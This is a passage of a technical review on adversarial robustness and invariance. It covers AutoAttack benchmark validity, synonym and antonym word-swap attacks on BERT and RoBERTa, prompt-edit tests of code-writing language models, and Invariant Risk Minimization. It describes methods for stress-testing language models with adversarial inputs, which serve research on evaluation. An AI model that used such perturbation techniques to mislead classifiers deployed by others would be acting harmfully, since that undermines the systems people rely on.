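*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports similar images for a different defence, which combines predictions from several layers of a network and several resolutions of the image. Within the 8/255 bound, Fort's attack changed the model's answer for one photograph from "house" to "road" and for another from "sea" to "mountain". He showed both altered images to a lecture audience with a short list of classes, and most people agreed with the model's new answers. Fort writes that he found such cases "not infrequently" but gives no count. Two images judged against a short list of classes are enough to show that the effect occurs, but are little help in estimating how common it is.

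In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust models classify images roughly as people do, as these results might suggest. They used an image generator to search for pictures on which pairs of robust classifiers confidently disagreed, drawing the pairs from four classifiers for ImageNet, the larger collection of photographs. For example, one classifier labelled a picture a lion and the other labelled it a race car. The search produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for a sample of them, with ten people judging each sampled picture.

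Each classifier agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made so that it and another classifier gave opposite answers. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The paper describes the classifiers' agreement with people as roughly at chance, but the design guarantees an average of 50%, because whichever class a person chose matched exactly one of the two classifiers' answers. The informative result is that none of the four classifiers agreed with people clearly more often than the others, even though their robust accuracy ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%.

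Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem by also testing 17 other robust models that had not been used to make the pictures. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap would presumably be smaller on ordinary photographs, because these pictures were chosen for being ones that robust models disagree about. Robustness may still bring models somewhat closer to people. The paper describes earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people tended to agree with a robust model when it disagreed with an ordinary one.

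Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric explanation for the mismatch. They sample from the set of all images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence, by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network reaches that confidence. They then estimate the number of independent directions in which these images vary. The estimate is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class.

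On this account, excess invariance causes excess sensitivity. The network labels many images "cat" even though they don't resemble one. There are so many of these images that almost any photograph, including one of a dog, is close to one of them, so a small alteration is enough to make the network label the photograph "cat". Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets of same-label images with fewer dimensions, as the theory predicts, but even in the most robust networks these sets had far more dimensions than the set of real photographs.

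The sampling method may exaggerate the difference between ordinary and robust networks. Random noise already varies in nearly every direction, and a small change is enough to make an ordinary network classify it as a cat, so the samples remain mostly noise. A robust network requires a larger change, which moves the samples further from the noise and could lower the estimate by itself. The comparison with photographs is also uneven, because people can recognise cats in many images that no camera would produce, such as drawings or grainy pictures. These objections do not undermine the central observation that the networks confidently classify noise images as cats.

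Salvatore and colleagues write that alterations that fool networks do not fool people. This fairly describes attacks on ordinary networks, but the deceptive images and Fort's two examples are exceptions. A robust model can therefore agree with people about some altered photographs and still confidently label images in which people see nothing.

### The case for keeping the benchmark

The strongest argument for the benchmark is that most of the errors it records are real. Of the leader's 2,629 failures, 1,902 (72%) were on images in which the evaluators could still find the original object. The other 727 images, which were invalid, also cannot explain the rise in the top score from 44.04% for a well-known 2018 model to 73.71% in 2024, since keeping the old labels on them would have added only about 7 points.

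A fixed bound and a shared attack also make it harder for researchers to overstate their results. Several published defences on the leaderboard score below 2%, including one at 0.28% and another at 0.00%. These defences would still have failed even if every invalid image had counted in their favour.

Mistakes in custom attacks show why a standard procedure is useful. Fort found that the code behind a reported break of the multi-resolution defence measured each round of changes from the previous round's output instead of from the original photograph. After 20 rounds, the changes could reach 160/255, twenty times the permitted size. The attack's developers acknowledged the error. With the limit enforced, Fort measured an accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where the faulty attack had reduced it to nearly zero. The two figures are not directly comparable because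 Fort, who helped to design the defence, tested a stronger version of it.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used simpler attacks than AutoAttack in its main comparison of image classifiers because AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, which left little to compare. It also cites criticism that AutoAttack's changes are large enough to detect easily. It still calls AutoAttack an important benchmark and reports its results alongside those from the simpler attacks.

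Bartoldson and colleagues propose having people identify the invalid images so that the benchmark can exclude them. A single list would not work for every model, because AutoAttack alters the same photograph differently for each one. Automatic filters may not be reliable. In Borji's experiments, detectors based on the model's confidence flagged none of the heavily altered photographs. A detector based on the network's internal features flagged all of them until Borji adapted the attack to evade it.

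An option that takes less work is to leave the test unchanged and have people label a random sample of each leading model's failures. For the current leader, 200 images would be enough to estimate the share that are invalid, about 28%, to within roughly 6 points. Publishing that share next to the score would show how much of the remaining gap a better model could legitimately close.

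## Text classifiers trained to ignore changes of wording

People usually have to judge whether altering an image has changed the true answer. This is easier to check with text, because replacing a word with a synonym usually preserves the true answer and replacing it with an antonym often changes it. A program with word lists can therefore make both kinds of adversarial example. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, used such swaps to find out whether a classifier trained to ignore synonym swaps also starts to ignore antonym swaps. In most of their tests it did, although its accuracy on unaltered sentences hardly changed.

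### Synonym swaps and antonym swaps

Chen and colleagues chose two tasks in which a classifier compares a pair of sentences. In natural language inference, the classifier decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). The sentences for this task came from the MNLI dataset. In the other task, the classifier decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The classifiers were BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that developers often adapt for such tasks.

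One pair of Quora questions reads "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and "What's the main difference between digital and analog?" BERT correctly called them duplicates. When the program changed "digital" to "digitized" in the first question, BERT switched to "non-duplicate" with 92% confidence, which makes the new pair a sensitivity-based adversarial example. When the program instead changed "difference" to "sameness", BERT still answered "duplicate", with 98% confidence, although the questions now asked for opposite things. That pair is an invariance-based example. (Chen and colleagues call the two kinds "fickle" and "obstinate".)

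The synonym attack may replace any number of words and succeeds if the classifier's answer changes. The antonym attack replaces one word and succeeds if the answer stays the same. It excludes neutral pairs and non-duplicate questions, because an antonym seldom changes their true answer. Chen and colleagues also tested a classifier of abusive comments, but they could almost always add abusive words without changing its answer, so there was no trade-off to measure.

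### Training on synonyms with SAFER

SAFER (Ye et al., 2020) is a certified training method for text. At each training step, it randomly replaces words in the sentences with others from their synonym lists and keeps the original labels. Chen and colleagues built these lists from GloVe, which represents words as vectors and places related words close together. They used the same lists for the synonym attack, so the test closely matched SAFER's training.

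The table shows MNLI results, with BERT first in each cell and RoBERTa second. A2T is a more conventional kind of adversarial training on synonyms. BAT is the remedy the paper proposes.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pairs | Synonym attacks that succeed | Antonym attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.0% / 87.7% | 36.6% / 30.9% | 57.5% / 55.9% |
| A2T | 84.4% / 87.0% | 21.7% / 19.8% | 56.5% / 56.8% |
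| SAFER | 83.8% / 86.2% | 10.6% / 10.0% | 63.3% / 67.2% |
| BAT, pairwise | 84.0% / 87.2% | 26.7% / 27.3% | 35.5% / 38.7% |
| BAT, triplet | 84.7% / 87.4% | 25.7% / 27.5% | 34.3% / 33.0% |

With SAFER, the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT fell from about 36% to 11%, but antonym attacks' success rate rose from about 56% to 63% (the paper's text and table differ slightly on the starting figure). For RoBERTa, the success rate of antonym attacks rose from about 56% to 67%.

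BERT's accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points and RoBERTa's by 1.6, and a developer could not have inferred from either loss that the classifier had become less responsive to antonyms. On the Quora questions, accuracy even rose by about 0.1 points for both models, while antonym attacks succeeded 5 to 6 points more often.

The trade-off is not inevitable. A2T reduced the success of synonym attacks on BERT by about two-fifths and barely changed that of antonym attacks on MNLI, although the paper seems to report only one A2T run. When the attacks added or removed a "not" instead of swapping in an antonym, there was also no significant trade-off on MNLI, though there was one on the Quora questions. The damage therefore seems to depend on how strongly the training enforces invariance, as it did with the digits.

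### Balanced Adversarial Training

Balanced Adversarial Training (BAT) adds antonyms to the training objective. For a sentence pair x with label y, let x_s be a version with synonyms and x_a a version with an antonym. The pairwise loss is

−log f(y|x) + α d(x, x_s) + β max(0, m − d(x, x_a)),

where f(y|x) is the probability the classifier gives to the label and d is the distance between its internal representations of two inputs, from 0 to 1. (The paper prints the first term without its minus sign.) The second term pulls the synonym version towards the original. The third pushes the antonym version away until it is at least m from the original. For BERT on MNLI, the best settings were α = 1, β = 1.2 and m = 1.

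If a classifier represents every input identically, both distances are zero, so the synonym term has its best possible value, but the antonym term adds 1.2 to the loss. A classifier that places the synonym version at distance 0.1 and the antonym version at 0.9 has a loss of 0.1 + 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.22. The antonym term therefore penalises the constant classifier, which would score best on invariance alone. The triplet version of the loss compares the two distances directly and requires the antonym version to be farther away than the synonym version by a margin.

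On BERT, BAT with the triplet loss resisted antonym attacks better than SAFER, with a success rate of 34% instead of 63% for the attacks, but it resisted synonym attacks less well, with a rate of 26% instead of 11%. BAT did better than normal training on both. It also looks best against an attacker who can choose the more effective kind of swap, since the higher of the two success rates is 34% for BAT, 57% for normal training and 63% for SAFER.

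These figures probably overstate how well BAT handles antonym attacks, because a classifier counts as resisting one if its answer changes, even if the new answer is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the swap changes "employers" to "employee" in the hypothesis, so a premise about employers no longer shows whether the hypothesis is true. The right answer is presumably "neutral", but a classifier that switched to "contradiction" would also get credit. The loss doesn't check for the right answer either, since it pushes the two versions apart without using a label for the new one. BAT also trained on the same kind of antonym swap that the test used.

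### Swaps that break the assumed label

Replacing a word with a synonym or an antonym doesn't guarantee the label that the test assumes. Chen and colleagues point out that replacing "race" with "competition" in "the whole race of human kind" changes the meaning. An antonym can also leave the label unchanged. "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun" supports the hypothesis "we should have some outdoor activities", and it still does if "bad" replaces "great". Chen and colleagues judge that antonym swaps usually change the meaning, but they don't report having people check this.

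In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) studied two synonym attacks and found that 38% of the alterations introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the rules to match human judgements of meaning and grammar, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, trace much of the problem to words with several senses. "Urge" can replace "recommend" in a travel agent's advice but not in a film review. In one attack that takes synonyms from the dictionary WordNet, only 20% of 26,600 swaps fitted the sense of the original word. Nearest-neighbour lists did worse, since only about one of 30 candidates was a dictionary synonym in any sense.

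In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers whether individual word swaps from four attacks preserved the meaning. Even for the best attack, 24% of the swaps shown in context scored above "somewhat agree". An attack that changes several words is valid only if every swap preserves the meaning. If 24% of swaps do, two swaps both will about 6% of the time, and three about 1%. Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve meaning.

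That estimate does not give the share of wrong labels, because a football report with a poor synonym in it is still about sport. The lists that Chen and colleagues used were also probably cleaner, because they required neighbours to have a similarity of at least 0.8, compared with 0.5 for the best attack in Hauser and colleagues' study.

The attacks make the faults in the word lists worse because they search for swaps that succeed. A synonym attack searches for swaps that change the classifier's answer, and a false synonym is more likely to do that because it changes the meaning. An antonym attack searches for swaps that leave the classifier's answer unchanged, which favours antonyms that don't change the correct answer. Both success rates therefore probably overstate the classifier's errors, much as a proxy score overstates the quality of items selected for scoring well on it.

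Harmless antonyms also complicate the main result. If SAFER taught BERT to stop overreacting to words like "bad" in the weather example, antonym attacks would succeed more often even though BERT had improved. False synonyms would make BERT worse, because SAFER would train it to keep the old label after the meaning had changed. To find out how much of the rise consists of new errors, people would have to label a sample of the swapped sentences.

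### Small edits to programming problems

Language models that write programs can also overreact to harmless edits or ignore important ones. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six frontier models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, altered versions of 50 problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. Each version had up to ten successive edits of one kind, which deleted words, replaced ordinary words with obscure jargon, or swapped key words, such as "max" for "min". In half of the conditions, they also replaced the function's descriptive name with "solved".

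This produced 11,853 programs, which Ismailov and Asanova ran on the tests for the original problems. The table gives the share that passed. Without any edits, the models solved roughly 85% to 92% of the problems.

| Edit | Function name kept | Function name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted words | 85% | 65% |
| Jargon | 56% | 46% |
| Swapped key word | 46% | 34% |

The columns are not quite comparable, because only three of the models were tested on the deletions or given the original function names. The three "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, were no more responsive than the others. With jargon, their pass rate on the original tests was 4 percentage points higher. The paper also describes the longest deletions as removing 90% of the prompt, but its method section states that each step deletes 10% of the remaining words, which would leave about 35% after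 ten steps.

A program that passes the original tests still solves the original problem, which is probably what the user wants even when words have been deleted from the prompt. Someone whose prompt has lost half its words would be glad if the model worked out the rest from the function name. The paper's abstract calls this behavior over-robustness, but its introduction calls deletions harmless noise that a model should ignore or ask about. The tests also cannot show whether the model reconstructed the problem or had memorized it.

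*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for reconstruction. Removing one requirement from a problem lowered the pass rate by 11.8 points on HumanEval, whose problems consist of little more than a short description, but by only 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench, where examples and format rules repeat much of the information. Memorization does not easily explain this difference, because HumanEval problems are more likely to be in the training data. However, the models solved far fewer LiveCodeBench problems before anything was removed, so their pass rate had less room to fall.

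Replacing jargon is also a poor test of stubbornness. One problem asks for the number of segments in a string, where a segment is an unbroken run of "non-space characters". The edits changed this to "non-space phonemes", and every model still split the string at the spaces, which is probably the most sensible reading.

Passing the original tests after a key word has changed seems more like a sign that the model ignored the change, but only if the change altered the required output. Claude Sonnet 4 made the word swaps, and the paper reports no check of them. Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that some altered problems may still fit the original tests. Failing those tests does not show that a model adapted to the change, either. The abstract attributes all the failures, 54% of programs, to the edit, but some of these programs would have failed without it, and others may solve neither version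 of the problem.

### Later tests with new answers

*AlgoBench* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) removes part of this ambiguity by keeping an altered problem only if the old solution fails it. That check rejected 347 of 1,212 candidates (29%) because the old solution still worked. On the problems that passed all the checks, the pass rates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were 33.3% lower than on the originals. However, many of the new problems need a more advanced algorithm, so the drop reflects both the models' reuse of old solutions and the greater difficulty of the new problems.

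*Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (2025) comes closest to the test that the LeetCode study needed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues changed one piece of logic in each problem, wrote new tests, and had four programmers check the results. As a control, they reworded the original problems without changing the meaning. On the simple problems of MBPP+, changing the logic lowered accuracy by 11.8% of its original value on average, and rewording did not lower it. On the harder BigCodeBench, changing the logic lowered accuracy by 45.9% and rewording lowered it by 5.4%. For some of the larger models, changing the logic lowered accuracy considerably on the hard problems but not on the simple ones.

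Zhang and colleagues also compute an index by multiplying the relative drop in accuracy by the similarity between a model's new programs and the old solutions. Training Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce reference solutions raised its accuracy on unchanged BigCodeBench problems from 25.9% to 27.6%, but also raised the index from 0.07 to 0.18. Rewarding it for working programs instead gave an accuracy of 26.8% and an index of 0.08. As with SAFER, a developer who checked only the original problems would have missed the drawback. The index is weaker evidence of copying than of failure, since average similarity on BigCodeBench was only about 0.2 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

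The finding that function names influence models has been better supported, though the effect varies by model. Akli and colleagues found that rewording the description did not lower Claude Sonnet 4's score on HumanEval, but rewording it and renaming the function and its inputs lowered the score by 7.3 points. The renaming did not lower the scores of two of the ten models they tested. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) describes a model that completed a partly written program according to the program's misleading new names instead of the operations already in the code.

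Negation allows a simpler test, because a correct answer to the original question is wrong for the negated one. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it repeated that answer ("Madrid") in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The figure was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Some repetitions may occur because the model interprets the "not" as a mistake, since few people ask such questions. But models repeated themselves more often when they were more confident in the original answer, and Yoon and colleagues traced this to an internal process that suppresses the original answer too weakly when support for it is strong.

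## Classifiers trained to be invariant across environments

In the earlier cases, developers decided in advance what the classifier should be invariant to, such as small pixel changes or synonym substitutions. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes using the data to determine which features a classifier should ignore. Its example is a classifier trained on photographs of cows, mostly in green pastures, and camels, mostly in deserts. The classifier learns to rely on the background, as the insect classifier relied on foliage.

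Developers usually shuffle all their training data together, which hides useful differences between its sources. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and that 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in the other. The link between grass and the label "cow" varies by country, but the animal's shape is linked to the label in the same way in both. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore keep the data in separate environments, each collected under its own conditions, and look for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. They call this method invariant risk minimisation (IRM). Ordinary training, which pools the data and minimises the average loss, is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

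### From the principle to a penalty

A network computes features from an input, and a final step turns the features into an answer. IRM looks for features for which one and the same final step is the best possible in every environment. Among those, it takes the ones with the lowest loss. Solving this exactly is hard, because every candidate set of features requires finding the best final step for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train networks on a simpler objective, IRMv1:

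sum over environments e of [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ].

Here Φ is the network's output, R_e is its average loss (the "risk") in environment e, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and w is a dummy multiplier on every output, fixed at 1. If making all the outputs slightly larger or smaller would lower the loss in some environment, the slope of that loss with respect to w is not zero, and the penalty increases. The penalty therefore tests whether the outputs have the right overall scale in every environment at once.

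### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on MNIST digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, and flipped the label at random for 25% of the images. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour agreed with the resulting label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

A classifier that uses only colour is right on 85% of the training images (if the two environments are equally large) and 10% of the test images. One that uses only the digit's shape is right on 75% of the images in every environment. The table compares these calculated figures with the networks' results.

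| Classifier | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Network trained with ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Network trained with IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Network trained with ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The ERM network relied mainly on colour. It presumably also memorised some of the training labels, since colour and shape together cannot give more than 85% accuracy. The IRM network came within about six points of the network that was given no colour information.

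These accuracies measure agreement with the noisy labels. Measured against the actual digits, a perfect shape classifier would score 100%, and the colour classifier would score 70% and 65% in the two training environments. The label noise therefore makes the worse classifier look better in training. With less than 15% noise, shape would have had the higher training accuracy, and the example would have been much less persuasive.

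A small calculation with labels y = +1 and y = −1 and the squared loss ½(Φ − y)² shows how the penalty works. The slope at w = 1 is the average of Φ² minus the average of Φ × y. If the network outputs +c or −c according to a feature that agrees with the label with probability p, the slope is c² − c(2p − 1), which is zero if c = 2p − 1. For shape, c = 0.5 makes the slope zero in both training environments. Colour needs c = 0.8 in one and 0.6 in the other, so no single positive value avoids the penalty in both.

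With c = 0.7, the colour classifier has a total loss of 0.51 over the two environments, compared with 0.75 for the shape classifier. The colour classifier's total penalty is about 0.01, so the shape classifier has the lower objective value only when λ exceeds roughly 25.

### The penalty on a constant output

The slope c² − c(2p − 1) is also zero when c = 0, whatever the feature. A network that outputs zero for every image has no penalty in any environment, because multiplying zero by w changes nothing. Invariance alone therefore does not distinguish the shape classifier from a useless one, just as the spam filter that labelled everything "not spam" had a perfect invariance score. Arjovsky and colleagues knew about the constant output and relied on the loss term to exclude it. In the example, the constant output has a total loss of 1.0, higher than that of either feature.

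That works in the calculation but can fail when developers enforce the penalty strictly on real data. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) took three environments with 25% label noise and shifted the percentages slightly, as random sampling would, to values such as 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%. Only a classifier that always outputs zero then had a penalty of exactly zero in all three environments, so strict enforcement left no useful classifier. A moderate λ still gave nearly the same classifier as before the shift. The developer needs a λ large enough to discourage using colour but not so large that the output collapses to zero, and Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

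*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), a reply to IRM, reports what looks like a collapse of IRMv1 to a classifier that outputs zero for every input. With one of the two optimisation schemes the paper compares, IRMv1 had a loss of 0.69 on coloured digits in both training and testing. That is ln 2, the logistic loss (in natural logarithms) of such a classifier. ERM had a test loss of 1.44, so a developer who compared the methods by test loss alone would have counted the collapse as an improvement. The other scheme lowered IRMv1's training loss to 0.62 but left its test loss at 0.69. The paper's alternative penalty reached a test loss of 0.64 at best, and a network that ignored colour reached 0.58.

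### When the penalty accepts colour

Kamath and colleagues also found that the penalty can be zero for a classifier that depends on colour. They reduced the coloured digits to two bits, one for the digit's class and one for its colour, and lowered the label noise to 10%. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and 10% in testing. The table gives the squared loss of the best classifier under each objective. IRMv1 approaches the strict form of the penalty as λ grows.

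| Objective | Colour agrees 80% | Colour agrees 75% | Colour agrees 10% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM principle | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Penalty, strictly enforced | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Constant zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The classifier chosen by the strict penalty outputs about 0.96 when shape and colour both point to the positive class and 0.29 when only shape does. In the training environments, the first output is slightly too high and the second too low, but the slope adds the two errors together and they cancel. They also cancel in the test environment, even though the outputs there are badly wrong. The average label is 0 when the classifier outputs 0.96 and 0.98 when it outputs 0.29. A penalty on the overall scale cannot detect these errors, but the full principle does because it allows the final step to adjust each output separately.

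Adding training environments does not help if colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in all of them. For the squared loss, this kind of failure occurs when the label noise is below 14.64% or above 85.36%. The original coloured digits have 25% noise, which is outside both ranges, so the penalty led the classifier to rely on shape.

In this example, the damage is only to confidence. ERM, the full principle and the strict penalty all give the answer that shape suggests for every image, so all three are 90% accurate in every environment, and a developer who measured only accuracy would see no difference. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on digits coloured in this way, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM in test loss. It fell further behind ERM in a network that processed shape and colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit model.

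### Too few environments

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski asked how many environments IRM needs. In their model, each input mixes invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, with environmental features, whose average for each class differs between environments. They assume unlimited data, so none of the failures they find comes from small samples.

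If the input is a linear mixture of the features and the classifier is linear, IRM finds the best invariant classifier when there are more training environments than environmental features, except in degenerate cases. With fewer environments, some classifier that uses environmental features satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower loss than the best invariant one, so IRM selects it instead.

An example with two countries and two environmental features, grass and clouds, shows why. Suppose cow photographs average 1 for grass and 2 for clouds in one country, and 2 for grass and 1 for clouds in the other. Camel photographs have the negatives of these averages, and the spread is the same everywhere. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 3 for cows in both countries, so the best classifier based on the sum is the same in both. IRM therefore treats the sum as invariant. Photographs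 from a third country, where both features average 1 for cows, would reveal the problem because the sum there averages 2.

The condition of Rosenfeld and colleagues requires fewer environments than the guarantee that Arjovsky and colleagues proved for linear regression. It is still hard to meet, because photographs vary in lighting, season, camera and much else, and few datasets come from that many separately recorded sources. Arjovsky and colleagues called their own condition pessimistic because two environments often sufficed in their experiments. Two environments also satisfy the condition of Rosenfeld and colleagues for the coloured digits, which have only one environmental feature.

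Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for non-linear classifiers is more pessimistic. They construct a classifier that uses only the invariant features on inputs that resemble the training data, and every feature on all other inputs. Very few training inputs are of the second kind, so the penalty is almost zero. In an environment far enough from the training ones, nearly all inputs are of that kind, and the classifier behaves like one trained with ERM. If the environmental features' correlation with the label is also strongly reversed there, the classifier can be wrong more than 97% of the time. Several later variants of IRM fail on similar constructions, including one that penalises differences in loss between environments.

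This proves that a bad classifier can satisfy the objective almost perfectly, but it does not show that training would find one. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap, which in effect lets the network memorise them. The coloured-digit environments overlap completely, since each contains red and green versions of every digit in different proportions.

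### How model selection decides the ranking

Developers normally choose a training method's settings, such as λ and the number of training steps, by keeping the version that does best on held-out data. With coloured digits, which classifier scores higher depends on where the held-out data come from. On images held out from the training environments, a colour classifier scores 85% and a shape classifier 75%, so the developer discards the version that learned shape. Holding out the whole environment in which colour matches the label 80% of the time gives the same ranking, 80% to 75%. The shape classifier scores higher only in the test environment, by 75% to 10%, and a developer preparing for unknown conditions has no labels from that environment.

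Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for IRM by trying random ones and keeping the network with the highest minimum accuracy over the training and test environments. They chose ERM's settings arbitrarily. Kamath and colleagues point out that this gave IRM a considerable advantage. They repeated the experiment 100 times with random settings and the squared loss. IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM in test loss, which suggests that the original result was not only due to how the settings were chosen. But the run with the best value of the training objective, which a developer without test data might keep, did notably worse in testing than a predictor that always outputs zero.

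Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on the original IRM paper, examined this problem across the field of domain generalisation in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). The field trains classifiers on several environments ("domains") for use in new ones. They argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for selecting the final model. Their testbed, DomainBed, has seven datasets, nine methods and three selection rules. When they implemented the methods carefully and tested them under the same conditions, ERM performed as well as the best published methods on all the datasets. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) takes this to mean that earlier reported gains came largely from inconsistent testing.

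Information about the test can also leak in before training begins, because most image classifiers start from a network already trained on ImageNet. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) found signs of leakage that were strongest when the test domain resembled ImageNet and absent when it was very different. Training from scratch would avoid this, but many datasets are too small and few developers work that way. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about networks trained on huge collections of web images, which may already include the styles a benchmark treats as new.

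### Benchmarks on which the spurious feature still helps

DomainBed's result could mean that invariance methods do not work, or that the tests never required invariance. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* On many benchmarks, classifiers that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in the new one, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. If relying on a spurious feature (one whose link to the label does not last) lowered accuracy in the new environment, classifiers that gained accuracy from that feature in training should lose it in the test.

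Suppose a classifier for the coloured digits follows colour on a random share s of the images and shape on the rest. Its training accuracy is 75 + 10s per cent. If colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in the test environment, its test accuracy is 75 + 5s per cent, so both figures rise as it relies more on colour. A classifier that has learned to ignore colour then ranks last on the benchmark. If colour agrees only 10% of the time, test accuracy is 75 − 65s per cent and the ranking reverses. Both test environments are new, but ignoring colour improves test accuracy only in the second.

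Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a change of environment reveals reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. In their audit, most of the leading datasets still showed accuracy on the line. The researchers call such datasets misspecified as tests of robustness to spurious features. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the audit covered datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of real-world data such as satellite and tissue images.

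Stanford HAI describes a network that learned to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Testing the network at a second hospital would not expose this reliance on tubes if the patients there had also been treated before their X-rays. The test would need to include patients who had not yet received a tube, for whom a diagnosis matters most.

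Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural events that break a correlation, such as a pandemic. They also advise against averaging results over datasets, because the average would obscure the results from the few informative ones. They prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line, but the absence of this pattern does not show that a benchmark is suitable. If their conditions guarantee that the pattern disappears, a benchmark that shows it is unsuitable, but noisy labels or a very small test set could also hide it.

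The choice of training environments also matters. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) tested several methods on coloured digits, with an environment in which colour indicated the wrong label 90% of the time. The methods were far less accurate there than usual. Adding another environment with reversed colours to training greatly narrowed this gap, because the methods could then learn from examples of the reversal.

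A benchmark's average may also conceal informative cases. In the example with 80% agreement, a colour classifier is wrong on all of the 20% of test images whose colour disagrees with the label, while a shape classifier is right on 75% of them. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced OODSelect, a method that searches for such subsets in standard benchmarks. In some benchmarks, classifiers with higher training-environment accuracy did worse on a subset containing more than half of the test examples. Because OODSelect searches for this pattern, it would find some such subsets by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation given the size of the subsets and the recognisable features their examples share.

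These benchmarks can still be useful. If colour keeps agreeing with the label 80% of the time wherever developers use the classifier, using colour is the right choice, and a test that rewards it measures the target correctly. But a high score is not evidence that the classifier would perform well if the correlation reversed.

### Where the principle holds

Much of the criticism concerns the penalty rather than the principle. In the two-bit model, applying the full principle yields the shape classifier from any two different training environments, even with 10% noise, where the penalty fails. Kamath and colleagues show that almost any two environments are also enough in a broad class of problems where the environments vary smoothly in a certain mathematical sense. When they wrote, nobody had a practical way to train a network on the full principle, and they left that as an open problem.

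They also found a case in which the full principle leads to a bad choice. Two classifiers are invariant. One has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the other has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ differs between environments and can be anything from −1/6 to 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second classifier, although it does worse wherever θ is positive. The extra loss in this example is small, since the total never exceeds 0.50, but the example shows that a stable relation to the label does not guarantee a stable loss.

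Arjovsky and colleagues expected ERM to do well on many ordinary tasks. When people label photographs by looking at them, the relation between picture and label is nearly the same everywhere, and a network with enough varied data can learn it without an invariance penalty. This may partly explain why ERM did so well on DomainBed's images. The group expected invariance to help more when the label doesn't come from looking at the picture, as when a network predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray.

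Later papers tend to state their assumptions about the new environment more openly. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) requires developers to draw a diagram of which causal relations may differ there, then searches for the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss across the environments the diagram allows. The result is only as reliable as the diagram, but other researchers can inspect and dispute a diagram more easily than a value of λ.

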